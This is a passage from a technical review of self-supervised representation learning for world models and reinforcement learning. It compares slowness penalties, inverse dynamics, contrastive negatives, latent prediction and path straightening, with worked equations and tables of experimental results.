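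These runs also tested a possible fix within SIGReg. If several frames from one episode enter the same statistical test, a collapsed encoder produces repeated values, which look less Gaussian than independent ones, so the test penalises collapse slightly. With SIGReg's weight increased 16-fold, the predictor began ignoring actions at epoch 57 instead of epoch 13. The collapse still happened, and χ was at most 0.016 in every run that continued past epoch 50.

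### Robot videos from many rooms

The videos came from DROID, a collection of about 75,000 recordings of people operating robot arms remotely. The scene, lighting and objects change between recordings. On DROID, differences between episodes accounted for 75% of the variance in the learned representations, compared with 28% in the simulated Cube task, where the scene hardly varies.

The researchers again scored each planned path by how closely it followed the expert's recorded movement, using 16 held-out clips. A score of 100% means the two paths are identical, and 0% is the score for not moving the arm. One collapsed model ended training at −81%. With an inverse dynamics loss, the score was 31%. In tests on two simulated tasks, this kind of score was related to progress but didn't reliably predict success, so it is more useful for ranking planners than for judging how well they would work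 on a real robot.

*Effective rank*, a common check for ordinary collapse, failed to detect the problem. It estimates how many independent directions a representation uses, and with SIGReg it was high in every model, including those whose plans did no better than keeping the arm still.

### Training the representation to reveal the action

If all the frames in an episode have exactly the same representation, the network that predicts the action for an inverse dynamics loss can do no better than predict the episode's average action. When the actions have unit variance and are unrelated to the scene, its squared error is at least 1. With the weight of 50 used in one DROID experiment, this adds at least 50 to the loss, and a larger batch doesn't reduce it.

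In simple environments, the inverse dynamics loss can also prevent ordinary collapse on its own. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a world model, SMWM, with only a prediction loss and an inverse dynamics loss. When one dot followed the agent's actions and another moved at random, the representation varied mainly in two directions, matching the two coordinates of the controlled dot's position. But on DROID, models without SIGReg collapsed at every inverse dynamics weight tested, so both SIGReg and the inverse dynamics loss were necessary.

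Inverse dynamics requires a record of the actions, which most videos lack. It also doesn't train the encoder to represent things that the agent doesn't control. In the three-dot experiment, it reduced the error for the controlled dot to 0.035, but the error for the stationary dot was 0.27, close to that of guessing. This is harmless if the stationary dot represents a stain on the wall, but not if it marks the goal. Reconstruction recovered both dots, with errors below 0.03.

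Inverse dynamics doesn't remove distractors from the representation either. It ensures that action-related information is present, but adds no penalty for keeping the rest.

### Noise that changes slowly

Real backgrounds often lie between the two extremes of the dot experiment. Daylight, for example, fades over minutes. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, repeated the experiment with noise whose speed they could vary. If $d_t$ is the amount by which a noise pixel differs from its average, then

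$$d_t = \alpha\, d_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; n_t$$

where $n_t$ is fresh noise with a mean of zero. If α is 0, the noise is new in every frame, and if α is 1, it never changes. In between, the correlation time is $\tau = -1/\ln\alpha$. With α = 0.9, this is 9.5 frames, after which the correlation with the original noise has dropped to 37%.

The study compared two sources of negatives for its contrastive loss. The usual method takes them from other trajectories at the same time step, while the study's alternative takes them from other time steps in the same trajectory.

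Suppose an encoder represents only a fixed background, and each trajectory has 17 frames. If the negatives come from other trajectories, the background is enough to identify the correct match, and the loss can be close to zero. If they come from the same trajectory, all 17 candidates have the same representation and the loss is log 17, or about 2.8. The encoder can reduce this loss only by representing something that changes during the trajectory.

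When negatives came from other trajectories, the error in the dot's position rose steadily with the noise's correlation time and approached that of random guessing when the noise was fixed. Taking negatives from the same trajectory instead brought the error under fixed noise close to that of a network trained directly on the correct positions.

A second experiment used real videos of a swinging pendulum and a different model, which compressed pairs of frames into a few features. Without noise, a two-feature representation formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. Under fixed noise, drawing negatives from other trajectories broke the ring into separate clusters, one for each video. Drawing them from the same trajectory restored the ring. The two models are quite different, so the failure is more likely due to the choice of negatives than to some detail of the architecture.

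### Where negatives from the same trajectory fall short

The error was largest when the noise had a correlation time about as long as the trajectory. This noise is still predictable from frame to frame, but it changes enough over the trajectory to distinguish one moment from another, so it can again serve as a shortcut. The effect was small with moderately strong noise and grew as the noise got stronger. Longer trajectories reduced the peak error but didn't eliminate it. When the negatives came from other trajectories, longer trajectories didn't reduce the peak error.

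The method also needs trajectories that visit a wide range of states. If a robot spends a whole episode in one corner, all the negatives resemble the positive, however long the recording is. Repetitive movement causes a different problem. A pendulum returns to the same position on every swing, so the loss pushes identical states apart. Gulati and Nemenman suggest limiting such trajectories to one period.

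Anything else that stays constant within an episode gets lost along with the noise, including useful facts such as whether a door is locked or where the goal is.

The new method also needs less computation. With 256 trajectories of 17 frames, it makes about 74,000 comparisons per batch instead of 1.1 million. A typical training run on the dot videos took two minutes, down from more than three.

Neither experiment involved planning, but Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in a planner in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*. They put a different photograph behind a simulated robot arm in each episode and left the arm, the cube and their dynamics unchanged. The success rate of LeWM, which relies on SIGReg, fell from 74% to 52%. The error in reading the cube's position from LeWM's representation rose from 1.3 to 10.5 centimetres.

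Adding a contrastive loss with negatives from the same episode raised success only to 56%. With 50 test tasks, that gain could easily be chance. This loss treats all other frames as equally wrong, even those in which the arm has made nearly the same movement. Chen and colleagues corrected this by using *optical flow*, an estimate of how each part of the image has moved, to count frames with similar movement as partial matches. Success then rose to 78%.

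The table gives success rates in per cent. LIBERO-Object is another simulated robot task, in which most of the objects in view are irrelevant.

| World model | Cube, plain background | Cube, photographs | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 74 | 52 | 14 |
| LeWM with same-episode negatives | – | 56 | 34 |
| LeWM with same-episode negatives and optical flow | 76 | 78 | 54 |
| SMWM (inverse dynamics) | 84 | 78 | 40 |
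| PLDM (inverse dynamics and slowness) | 65 | 62 | 38 |

PLDM is the only model in the table with an explicit slowness penalty, and the photographs lowered its success by just 3 points. This suggests that an inverse dynamics loss can protect a model from slow distractors even when the model has a slowness penalty. But PLDM did worse than SMWM on the plain background too, and the models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what the slowness penalty contributed.

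Optical flow requires another trained network to process pairs of frames during training. It also assumes a static background, since moving scenery would change the estimated flow.

### Predicting what has changed

*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal of movement. It subtracts each frame from the next, which cancels everything that hasn't changed, and encodes the difference image with a second network. A third network has to predict this code from the representations of the two original frames, which it can do only if those representations contain information about what moved. SIGReg keeps the code for the difference image from collapsing, and the method needs no action labels.

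One experiment compared methods on a version of Pong in which the agent controls both bats. The scoreboard changes slowly while the ball moves fast. Separate networks were trained to estimate each object's state from the representation. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

| Model | Ball | Bats | Scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
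| LeWM (SIGReg) | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| SMWM (inverse dynamics) | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

In Pong, LeWM's representation kept only the scoreboard. SMWM's kept the bats, which the actions control, but lost the ball, which is essential to playing the game. An encoder with random weights preserved more information about the ball than either model, so training had removed information about it. Better settings largely solved the problem for LeWM in Pong, but not in two more complicated games.

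In one of the other games, a small dinosaur jumps over cacti. As LeWM's training continued, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 and then climbed back to 1, but the training loss showed no sign of a problem. Researchers therefore need to test what a representation contains, or how well it supports the task.

Karmann and colleagues also tested planning in four simulated environments, using a different piece of wood texture as the background in each episode. Average success was 20% for LeWM, 77% with inverse dynamics, 82% for MotionJEPA and 86% for MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics. The extra networks add computation during training, but the planner doesn't use them. Difference images include everything that moves, so this method would presumably preserve passers-by as well as the ball.

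### Rewarding change over time

A more direct remedy is to reverse the slowness penalty and reward the encoder for changing its output. *H-JEPA* tests this with a negative weight $-w$ on the slowness term. The method needs no action labels, and its effect on each feature is easy to work out.

For a feature with slowness Δ, let θ be the fraction of its change that even the best predictor can't foresee. Encoding the feature adds θΔ to the prediction loss and subtracts *w*Δ as a reward for change:

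$$\text{cost of the feature} = \Delta\,(\theta - w)$$

The background never changes, so its loss is zero. A feature is preferable to the background if its loss is negative, which happens when θ is less than *w*.

An arm that moves exactly as commanded has a θ of 0, pure frame-to-frame noise has a θ of 0.5, and a random walk has a θ of 1. If *w* is 0.3, a slightly unpredictable arm with θ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1 has a loss of −0.01, which favours it over the background. Noise, with a Δ of 2, has a loss of 0.4 and is excluded. A good value of *w* therefore exists if the arm is more predictable than the distractors.

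On DROID, there was hardly any room for such a weight, because about 51% of the change in a well-trained model's features was unpredictable, roughly the same as for pure noise. Weights equivalent to 0.057, 0.57 and 5.7 on this scale all kept the predictor from merely copying its input, but the final planning scores were 2%, −15% and −6%, compared with 31% for inverse dynamics. The 2% score was within the margin of error of not moving the arm. At the two larger weights, the objective favoured even noise over the background. The encoder had gone from representing only the room to representing almost anything that changed, with at least 84% of the variance within episodes.

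### Learning from videos without actions

Inverse dynamics has the strongest record on varied robot videos, but it needs action labels. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) studied what an encoder can learn without them in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed a finite number of underlying states and videos that cover them all. They proved that predicting future frames or recognising frames from the same video can recover the correct states from a reasonable amount of data if any noise in the images is independent from frame to frame.

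The guarantee no longer holds when there is *exogenous noise*, which is correlated over time but unaffected by the agent. Suppose a screen shows nine identical mazes, each with one moving figure. The agent controls one figure, but nothing in the video reveals which. A representation learned from the video would have to record all nine positions to be sure of including the right one. If each maze has 20 cells, the representation would have to distinguish about 512 billion combinations of positions, although only the controlled figure's 20 possible positions matter.

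The theorem makes this precise for an encoder that learns from video alone and then stays frozen. For any such method, there is an environment in which the agent's return falls short of the best possible by more than ε if the encoder has at most

$$2^{1/(4\varepsilon) - 1}$$

distinct outputs. For ε = 0.02 this is about 2,900, and for ε = 0.01 it is about 17 million. More videos don't help, and neither does more practice with the frozen encoder. With action labels, efficient learning is possible in the same environments.

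This is a worst case. In many videos, the agent's own movement is the best predictor of the next frame, so an encoder with limited capacity may mainly encode that movement.

The researchers also tested encoders in a grid world and two first-person shooting games, with ten coloured diamonds drawn over the image. The diamonds moved along fixed paths, so they were predictable without being slow. After pretraining, each encoder was frozen and a policy learned from reward using its output. With contrastive pretraining, agents failed completely, probably because the diamonds alone were enough to tell which frames belonged together. Encoders that predicted future images did better, but their performance still fell sharply in the grid world, especially when the diamonds were larger or more numerous. ACRO, which predicts the agent's action from two frames that may be several steps apart, gave the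 best results in all three environments.

### Does reward correct the fault?

Most of this evidence comes from world models that learned without reward. The dot and pendulum experiments tested only what a representation contained, while the robot experiments tested planning towards a goal image. Misra and colleagues did train agents on reward, but they froze the encoder, so reward couldn't restore information that pretraining had discarded.

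Training the encoder on reward as well can protect features that the task needs. Keeping a feature lowers the combined loss if it reduces the error in the value estimates by more than it adds to the slowness penalty. For the corridor patrol, that penalty is only about 0.011 at a weight of 1, so a small improvement is enough. But before the agent has found any reward, an estimate of zero everywhere fits its data perfectly, and encoding the robot's position can't improve the estimates. When rewards are rare, the encoder can therefore learn the background instead during early training.

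Training on reward doesn't reliably make an encoder ignore the background either. In KAGE-Bench, agents trained on reward often failed when the background changed, and Haket found that changing only the colour could shift an agent's Q-values considerably. Those agents had no slowness loss, and adding one would further encourage the encoder to keep such information.

None of these studies combined reward, a slowness penalty and a background that changes between episodes, so the size of the problem for such agents is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Dunion and colleagues' tests of TED, where agents generalised less well when the non-consecutive frames came only from the same episode or only from different episodes, rather than from both. Comparing frames within an episode therefore seems to help agents that learn from reward too, although TED doesn't penalise change.

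## When does the penalty constrain learning too much?

Even when the task depends on the slow content of an image, a slowness penalty has a drawback because it pulls together the representations of all consecutive states, including pairs that differ sharply in value or require opposite actions. How much this matters depends on the penalty's weight, whether later layers can undo the effect, and how much noise there is to remove.

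### Two neighbouring states

Suppose an agent steps between two states whose correct values, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are a distance *D* apart. The encoder gives each state a single feature, $z_1$ or $z_2$, and the value estimate is simply that feature, so the readout weight is 1. With a slowness penalty of weight *c*, the loss is

$$(z_1 - y_1)^2 + (z_2 - y_2)^2 + c\,(z_1 - z_2)^2$$

The penalty depends only on the gap between the features, $g = z_1 - z_2$, so their average can still match the average of the two values. Each estimate is then wrong by half of *D* − *g*, and the loss becomes

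$$\tfrac{1}{2}(D - g)^2 + c\,g^2$$

Its derivative is zero when $D - g = 2cg$, which gives

$$g = \frac{D}{1 + 2c}$$

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the learned gap between the two states' values is 83% of the true one, at 0.5 it is half, and at 2 it is a fifth. The learned value is too low for the better state and too high for the worse one. Longer training doesn't correct this, because these values minimise the loss.

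The formula assumes one crossing for every visit to each state. If crossings are rarer, the penalty has less effect. For example, if an agent visits the edge of a cliff and the ground below equally often but falls only once per 100 visits, a weight of 0.5 has the effect of 0.005, and the gap keeps 99% of its size. The penalty therefore shrinks gaps most when the agent crosses them often.

### How the readout can escape the penalty

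In a real network, the readout weight *w* can also change. The gap in estimated value is then *wg*, and for a fixed *w* the best solution is

$$wg = \frac{D}{1 + 2c/w^2}$$

The encoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking its features while the next layer scales them back up. At a penalty weight of 1, a readout weight of 1 preserves a third of the true gap, and a readout weight of 10 preserves 98%. As the readout weight grows, the penalty's effect on the values approaches zero, so a falling slowness loss doesn't prove that the encoder has discarded anything. This rescaling also makes the estimates more fragile, because a readout weight of 10 multiplies any encoder error on an unfamiliar image by 10.

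Weight decay, a common penalty on large network weights, partly closes this loophole. If it adds $b\,w^2$ to the loss, the cheapest way to produce a value gap of size *h* costs $2h\sqrt{bc}$ in total. The learned gap is then

$$h = \max\big(0,\; D - 2\sqrt{bc}\big)$$

Every gap now shrinks by the same amount instead of the same proportion. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 0.01, that amount is 0.2, so a gap in value of 10 shrinks only to 9.8, while a gap of 0.1 disappears.

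SFA's unit-variance constraint prevents features from shrinking to lower the slowness penalty. But the penalty still constrains what the representation can learn. A feature that jumps between neighbouring states ranks low in slowness, so a representation with few features leaves it out.

### Where neighbouring states have to differ

Large jumps in value between consecutive states are fairly uncommon. As we saw from the Bellman equation, value changes by only a few per cent per step on average when there is no reward and the discount factor is close to 1. Bigger changes come from large rewards, chance events and bad actions.

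Mountain Car, a test problem in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to leave it, illustrates this. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) plots the value of each position and speed. The plot has a sharp edge at the critical speed, because a car just below that speed needs another swing to get out. A well-driven car that is fast enough stays fast enough, so its path runs alongside the edge rather than across it. A slowness penalty on such paths does little harm, whereas a penalty that enforces smoothness over inputs would blur the edge. During early exploration, the car crosses the edge more often.

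The true value can change sharply in a single step, for example when a door closes. Suppose the goal is five steps away when the door is open and 40 when it is shut. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.95, the value falls from 0.77 to 0.13 when the door closes. At a penalty weight of 1, the learned values would differ by 0.22 instead of 0.65.

The penalty can also discourage the representation from changing abruptly at contact. When a gripper touches a cube, the image and the arm's position hardly change, but the same arm movement now moves the cube. Representing a small, fast object such as a ball incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the object's speed, even though a faster ball leaves the player less time to react.

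Velocity often changes faster than position. If the corridor robot drives at a constant speed and turns round at each wall, its velocity changes sign twice a minute. At one frame per second, with both signals scaled to unit variance, velocity has a Δ of 0.13 and position a Δ of 0.013. An encoder that can represent only one of them would keep position, although the robot needs both to predict where it will be next.

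Neighbouring states can also have similar values but require opposite actions. Someone balancing a pole has to move left if it leans left and right if it leans right, and the lean can change direction in a single step. Suppose moving left is better than moving right by 0.3 in one state and worse by 0.1 in the next. If a feature represents this advantage, the penalty pulls its two values, 0.3 and −0.1, towards their midpoint of 0.1. At a weight of 1, they become 0.17 and 0.03. The second now has the wrong sign, so the agent moves left when it should move right.

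### Do slowness penalties hurt in simple tasks?

The penalty may do the most harm in simple tasks. If the agent observes a few exact measurements instead of images and has plenty of data, there is little irrelevant variation to remove, so the penalty constrains learning with little benefit.

The two-state example supports this reasoning. Suppose the agent doesn't know the correct values and estimates each from *n* samples with noise variance σ². The expected squared error in the learned gap is

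$$\left(\frac{2cD}{1+2c}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{(1+2c)^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first part comes from the penalty's shrinking of the true gap, and the second from noise, which the penalty reduces. The error is smallest at

$$c = \frac{\sigma^2}{nD^2}$$

The best weight therefore falls in proportion to the amount of data. The table uses a true gap of 1 and a noise variance of 4:

| Samples per state | Error without penalty | Error with a weight of 1 | Best weight |
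|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

With four samples, the penalty cuts the error to a third, but with 400 the same penalty makes the error 22 times larger. The best weight is also smaller when the true gap between two states is large, but all pairs of states have to share one weight.

Direct evidence is scarce because few experiments vary the difficulty of the task or the weight of the penalty while keeping everything else the same. The closest comparison across levels of difficulty is *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues, 2023). It tested three auxiliary losses, for predicting the reward, the next observation, or the change in the observation, but excluded slowness because it was less common and because many such priors suit only particular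 problems.

The five tasks ranged from a pendulum with three measurements to a simulated humanoid with 292. On the pendulum, the losses made learning slightly faster but didn't improve the final result. With a one-legged hopping robot, they sped up one learning algorithm but not the other. The gains were clear in the three harder tasks and depended more on the task's complexity than on the number of measurements. In one task, a robot arm had to hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach. One algorithm learned nothing on its own but partly solved the task when it also learned to predict observations.

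These results suggest that auxiliary losses help little in simple tasks, but not that they do harm. Harm was unlikely in this design because the network always passed the original measurements to the agent along with the learned features, so no auxiliary loss could remove information. A slowness penalty could remove information if it were applied to an encoder that compresses its input.

Other negative results are weak evidence about simple tasks. Hakenes and Glasmachers' *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Feature Extraction* reported the disappointing slowness-loss results mentioned earlier, but its agent learned from images, so a lack of irrelevant variation is not the obvious explanation. In the racing study, agents with auxiliary losses learned more slowly, but mainly because of the dynamics losses.

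There is also evidence in the other direction. *Towards Learning Controllable Representations of Physical Systems* (2020) measured how much a representation changed for a given change in the true state of a physical system. It found that reinforcement learning worked better with representations that were both smooth and high in entropy. High-entropy representations spread different states out and so retain more information. This fits the two-state example, where the penalty does harm by reducing differences that the agent needs. However, the results are preliminary and cover a narrow range of tasks.

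If the best weight falls as data accumulate, it makes sense to reduce the penalty during training. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the opposite with a penalty on changes in the agent's actions, starting the weight low and raising it steadily so that the agent is free to discover rewarding behaviour first. The first argument concerns noisy estimates, while the second concerns exploration. No experiment described here compares the two schedules for a slowness penalty on representations.

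### A test with different weights on Push-T

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that varied the penalty weight. In Push-T, the agent moves a small pusher to bring a T-shaped block into a target position. The block stays still until the pusher touches it, so the dynamics change abruptly at contact.

The world model used DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of images and kept fixed. A small network on top compressed DINOv2's features and was trained together with a model that predicted the next representation. The planner adjusted a sequence of actions by gradient descent to bring the predicted result as close as possible to the goal. The evaluation used 50 episodes for each of three random seeds, with goals at most 25 steps away.

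One paper tested two additional losses at several weights: the usual squared difference between consecutive representations, and a time-contrastive loss that treated frames within a short window as matches and other frames from the same recording as negatives. Neither improved planning, and larger weights generally did more harm. Both did worse than the paper's own method, which straightens the path through the representation.

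Three things may explain this. The images are simple and have a plain background, so there was little irrelevant variation to remove. The model used only every fifth frame, so the penalty pulled together states five steps apart, and the pusher can make or lose contact within that time. The planner also measured plain distances between representations, with no trained readout to scale a shrunken contact feature back up.

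The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Blurred contacts may not be the cause, because the model had no variance constraint. It prevented collapse only by blocking gradients through the prediction target, and a strong slowness penalty may have caused collapse anyway. Wang and colleagues point to a familiar problem with the time-contrastive loss, which can separate nearby states when the recorded trajectory wanders.

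The comparison covers one task with a planner that doesn't learn from reward. It is good evidence that a slowness penalty isn't a safe default for tasks with frequent contact, but it doesn't show what would happen in the mazes, where slow features had helped other planners.

### Value learning picks up the jagged parts first

Some studies of how networks learn values seem to disagree about slowness. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which includes Q-learning, moves the value estimate of a state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lyle and colleagues showed that TD learning fits the fast-changing patterns in the value function before the smooth ones.

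For a table with one entry per state and a reversible walk, the error in a pattern with Laplacian eigenvalue λ shrinks over training time *t* in proportion to

$$e^{-(1-\gamma(1-\lambda))\,t}$$

The table gives the result for the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.95, at *t* = 2:

| Pattern | λ | Share of the initial error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 90% |
| Half a wave | 0.19 | 63% |
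| One wave | 0.69 | 24% |
| One and a half waves | 1.31 | 8% |
| Two waves | 1.81 | 3% |

If the agent instead used Monte Carlo learning, which learns from the actual total reward after each state, 14% of the error would remain in every pattern. TD learning is slower on the smooth patterns because it compares each state's estimate with the next, and neighbouring estimates are wrong by similar amounts, so their errors nearly cancel.

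Lyle and colleagues argue that neural networks generalise worse when their targets early in training vary sharply between nearby states, because the network learns to adjust each state separately. To measure this, they updated a network on one transition at a time and recorded how its predictions for other states changed. In Atari games with frequent rewards, Q-learning agents came to behave more like lookup tables, where changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Without rewards, an update to one state continued to affect many others.

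As a remedy, the researchers used *distillation*: they trained a new network to copy the finished agent's policy, so the new network never trains on the jagged early targets. They tested this on Procgen agents that had trained on ten levels of each game. On new levels, the copies did at least as well as the originals, and considerably better in five games. But distillation also gives the network fixed targets instead of moving ones, so avoiding the jagged targets may not account for the whole improvement.

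This finding partly supports slowness, because a value estimate that is a weighted sum of only slow features can't fit the fastest patterns at any stage. But this doesn't make TD learning any quicker on the smooth patterns, and the agent permanently loses the fast patterns, including any it needs. Lyle and colleagues found that Mountain Car's value function is mostly smooth but needs some fast patterns to represent its edge. They also cite earlier work in which neural networks' bias toward smooth functions made value estimates less accurate.

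Later theory shows that TD learning need not produce poor features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that a single TD update can move a network's hidden features towards the signal it needs to predict value. Even an inaccurate estimate for a later stage of an episode can teach the network something useful about an earlier stage. The proof applies to specially constructed environments in which the average learning target is a smooth, quadratic function of the observation, so it doesn't contradict the findings about jagged targets.

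### Making consecutive features less alike

The most direct challenge to slowness comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out new actions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, found that agents did better with a penalty that made the features of consecutive state-action pairs less alike:

$$\sum_i \phi(s_i, a_i)^\top \phi(s'_i, a'_i)$$

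Here φ is the last hidden layer of the Q-network, and $a'$ is the action whose value the agent uses in the learning target. The penalty addresses a problem the researchers observed in Atari games, where these dot products kept growing during Q-learning even after the average value estimates had settled. They stayed low when the network learned from actual total rewards, or when $a'$ was always the next action in the recording. The growth therefore depended on using actions that weren't in the data. The researchers traced it to noise in gradient descent, which favours solutions with large dot products when such actions appear in the targets.

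DR3 improved several existing methods. On 17 Atari games with 5% of the original data, the average score over training rose from 78 to 106 for one method and from 26 to 60 for another. After long training, the success rate rose from 24% to 73% in a medium-sized ant maze and from 3% to 28% in a large one.

At first sight, this is the reverse of a slowness penalty. But a slowness penalty acts on distance, and the two are related by

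$$\|\phi - \phi'\|^2 = \|\phi\|^2 + \|\phi'\|^2 - 2\,\phi^\top\phi'$$

If all feature vectors have length 1, reducing the distance between two of them increases their dot product, so a penalty on the distance conflicts with a penalty on the dot product. Both quantities can fall if the lengths can change. For example, the vectors (10, 0) and (10, 1) have a squared distance of 1 and a dot product of 100. Dividing both vectors by 10 reduces the squared distance to 0.01 and the dot product to 1.

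Length also matters for stability. Kumar and colleagues proved that TD learning with fixed features and a weighted sum can't converge if

$$\sum \phi^\top\phi' \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum \|\phi\|^2$$

Slowness alone can't cause this. If the features have the same average squared length for the current and next state-action pairs, the left-hand side is at most $\sum\|\phi\|^2$, which is less than the right-hand side. It can happen only if the features are longer, on average, for the next state and action. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 now and 1.1 at the next step, with no reward and γ = 0.95. If the readout weight is *w*, the current estimate is *w* and its target is 0.95 × 1.1*w* = 1.045*w*, so each update towards the target moves the target further away. With a perfectly slow feature, equal to 1 at both steps, the target is 0.95*w* and the estimate correctly shrinks to zero.

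Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this feedback *self-excitation*. They found that ordinary networks tend to respond most strongly to extreme actions far from the data, and Q-learning then selects those actions for its targets. They addressed this with layer normalisation, which rescales the values within each layer so that extreme inputs can't produce very large responses. When they added it to Diff-QL, an existing offline method, the average score on six ant mazes rose from 30 to 81. They also tried DR3's penalty with Diff-QL and tuned its weight, but it made no substantial difference. DR3's own maze results used another base method, so the penalty's benefit probably depends on what else keeps the values stable.

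A slowness prior on states is compatible with these findings because DR3's features describe a state together with an action, and the harmful similarity arises for actions the agent never took. An encoder can give neighbouring states similar representations while later layers still separate the actions. The risk is greater if the slowness penalty acts on the Q-network's last hidden layer, where it can also blur differences between actions. These studies don't directly test DR3 or layer normalisation with a slowness loss, and DR3's experiments don't cover agents that collect new data as they learn.

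## Is it better to smooth actions or straighten paths than to slow the features?

A slowness penalty counts every change in the representation as a cost, even when the agent caused the change on purpose. Researchers have tried other losses that also use the order of frames but restrict less:

| Loss | What it penalises | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness | The distance between consecutive representations | Only the direction of change |
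| Latent prediction | The gap between the predicted and the actual next representation | Large changes, if they are predictable |
| Straightening | The angle between one step and the next | The length of the steps |
| Action smoothing | The difference between consecutive actions | The representation |

For planning with a world model, the evidence favours latent prediction, often with some straightening. Action smoothing solves a different problem, jerky behaviour. Direct comparisons with slowness are rare. The clearest is the Push-T test in the previous section, where straightening helped but slowness didn't.

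### Predicting the next representation

In latent prediction, a predictor *f* receives the current representation and the action, and the loss compares its output with the next representation:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \|f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

If the robot gets a command to drive two metres, its position feature can change by two metres without adding to the prediction loss. A predictor can always copy its input, so the best possible predictor's loss is never higher than the slowness penalty.

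A slowness penalty and a prediction loss are almost equal for rare chance events. Suppose a feature jumps by *D* with probability *p* and otherwise stays the same. The average slowness penalty is $pD^2$. The best forecast is a change of $pD$, which leaves an average squared error of $p(1-p)D^2$. If a door closes at random once in 100 steps, the slowness penalty is 0.01*D*² and the prediction loss is 0.0099*D*². If the agent closes the door itself, the change can be predicted from the action, so the prediction loss is zero.

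Like the slowness penalty, latent prediction still needs protection against collapse and can settle on slow distractors.

*Learning Temporally-Consistent Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (McInroe, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2021) added an early version for agents that learn from reward, k-Step Latent (KSL), to the actor-critic method SAC. KSL encodes one observation and predicts the next three representations, feeding each prediction back in with the next action. A slowly updated target encoder produces the representations that KSL learns to predict.

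On six simulated control tasks learned from images, KSL's returns after 100,000 steps were on average 46.9% higher than those of DrQ, which trains on shifted images without an auxiliary loss. After 500,000 steps the lead was 14.5%. The researchers also froze each encoder and trained new agents on the other tasks. KSL had the highest average return in five of six comparisons, and its lead was statistically significant in three. This is evidence that the encoder transfers to new goals and robots, although the new agents still needed training.

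KSL has no slowness penalty, yet its consecutive representations were closer together than those of the other methods. Learning to predict may therefore produce some slowness by itself. However, the researchers measured plain distance, which also depends on the representation's overall scale.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* that latent prediction was enough to train a good representation, both for planning and as input to a policy and value function. Their "temporal consistency" means that predicted representations match later ones, which is different from slowness. With planning, their method trained 4.1 times faster than methods that use an ensemble of models. Without planning, it needed about as much experience as model-based methods and trained 2.4 times faster. It also greatly outperformed other model-free methods on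 simulated humanoids and dogs, which have many joints to control.

More recently, *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used latent prediction to train a world model for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The loss combined predictions over 20 steps, or one second, with SIGReg. All 20,000 training flights were simulated, across 500 versions of the drone with different mass, drag and motors. The paper reports that control transferred robustly to a real drone outdoors without further training, including with an added payload and different propellers. The varied simulations probably helped a good deal, so the result doesn't show how much latent prediction contributed. The model also received position and speed estimates instead of images, so there was little irrelevant background to remove.

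### Penalising turns

Straightening acts on the path through the representation. If $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ is one step, the loss is

$$L_{\text{curv}} = 1 - \cos(v_t, v_{t+1})$$

The loss is 0 if two successive steps point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if the second reverses the first. Multiplying all the features by the same factor does not change the loss, so shrinking them does not reduce it.

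Many planners minimise the straight-line distance to the goal. This distance falls at every step along a straight path, but on a strongly curved path it can rise even while the agent is approaching the goal. Suppose the representation follows three quarters of a circle of radius 1 and the goal is at the end. The distance starts at 1.41 and climbs to 2 before it falls to zero, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead would score the right route as a move away from the goal.

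Wang and colleagues, whose Push-T experiment appeared in the previous section, also gave a mathematical reason why straightening should help planners that use gradient descent. They assumed that the representation changes linearly:

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$$

If *A* is the identity matrix *I*, an action shifts the final representation by the same amount whether the agent takes it early or late. Otherwise, later steps can stretch the effect of an early action in some directions and shrink it in others. The planner's objective then becomes a long, narrow valley, where gradient descent is slow.

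The *condition number* κ measures how narrow the valley is, as the ratio of its steepest to its shallowest curvature. Let ε be the size of $A - I$, measured by the most it can stretch any vector of length 1. For a plan of *K* steps and ε below 1, the theorem states that

$$\kappa \leq \kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

If $\kappa(B)$ is 1 and ε is 0.1, the bound on the condition number is about 5 for a plan of 5 steps, but about 15,000 for 25 steps. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the 25-step bound to 2.6. With the best fixed step size, each update removes at least a third of the remaining error when the condition number is 5, but may remove as little as 0.01% when it is 15,000.

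### What the theorem leaves out

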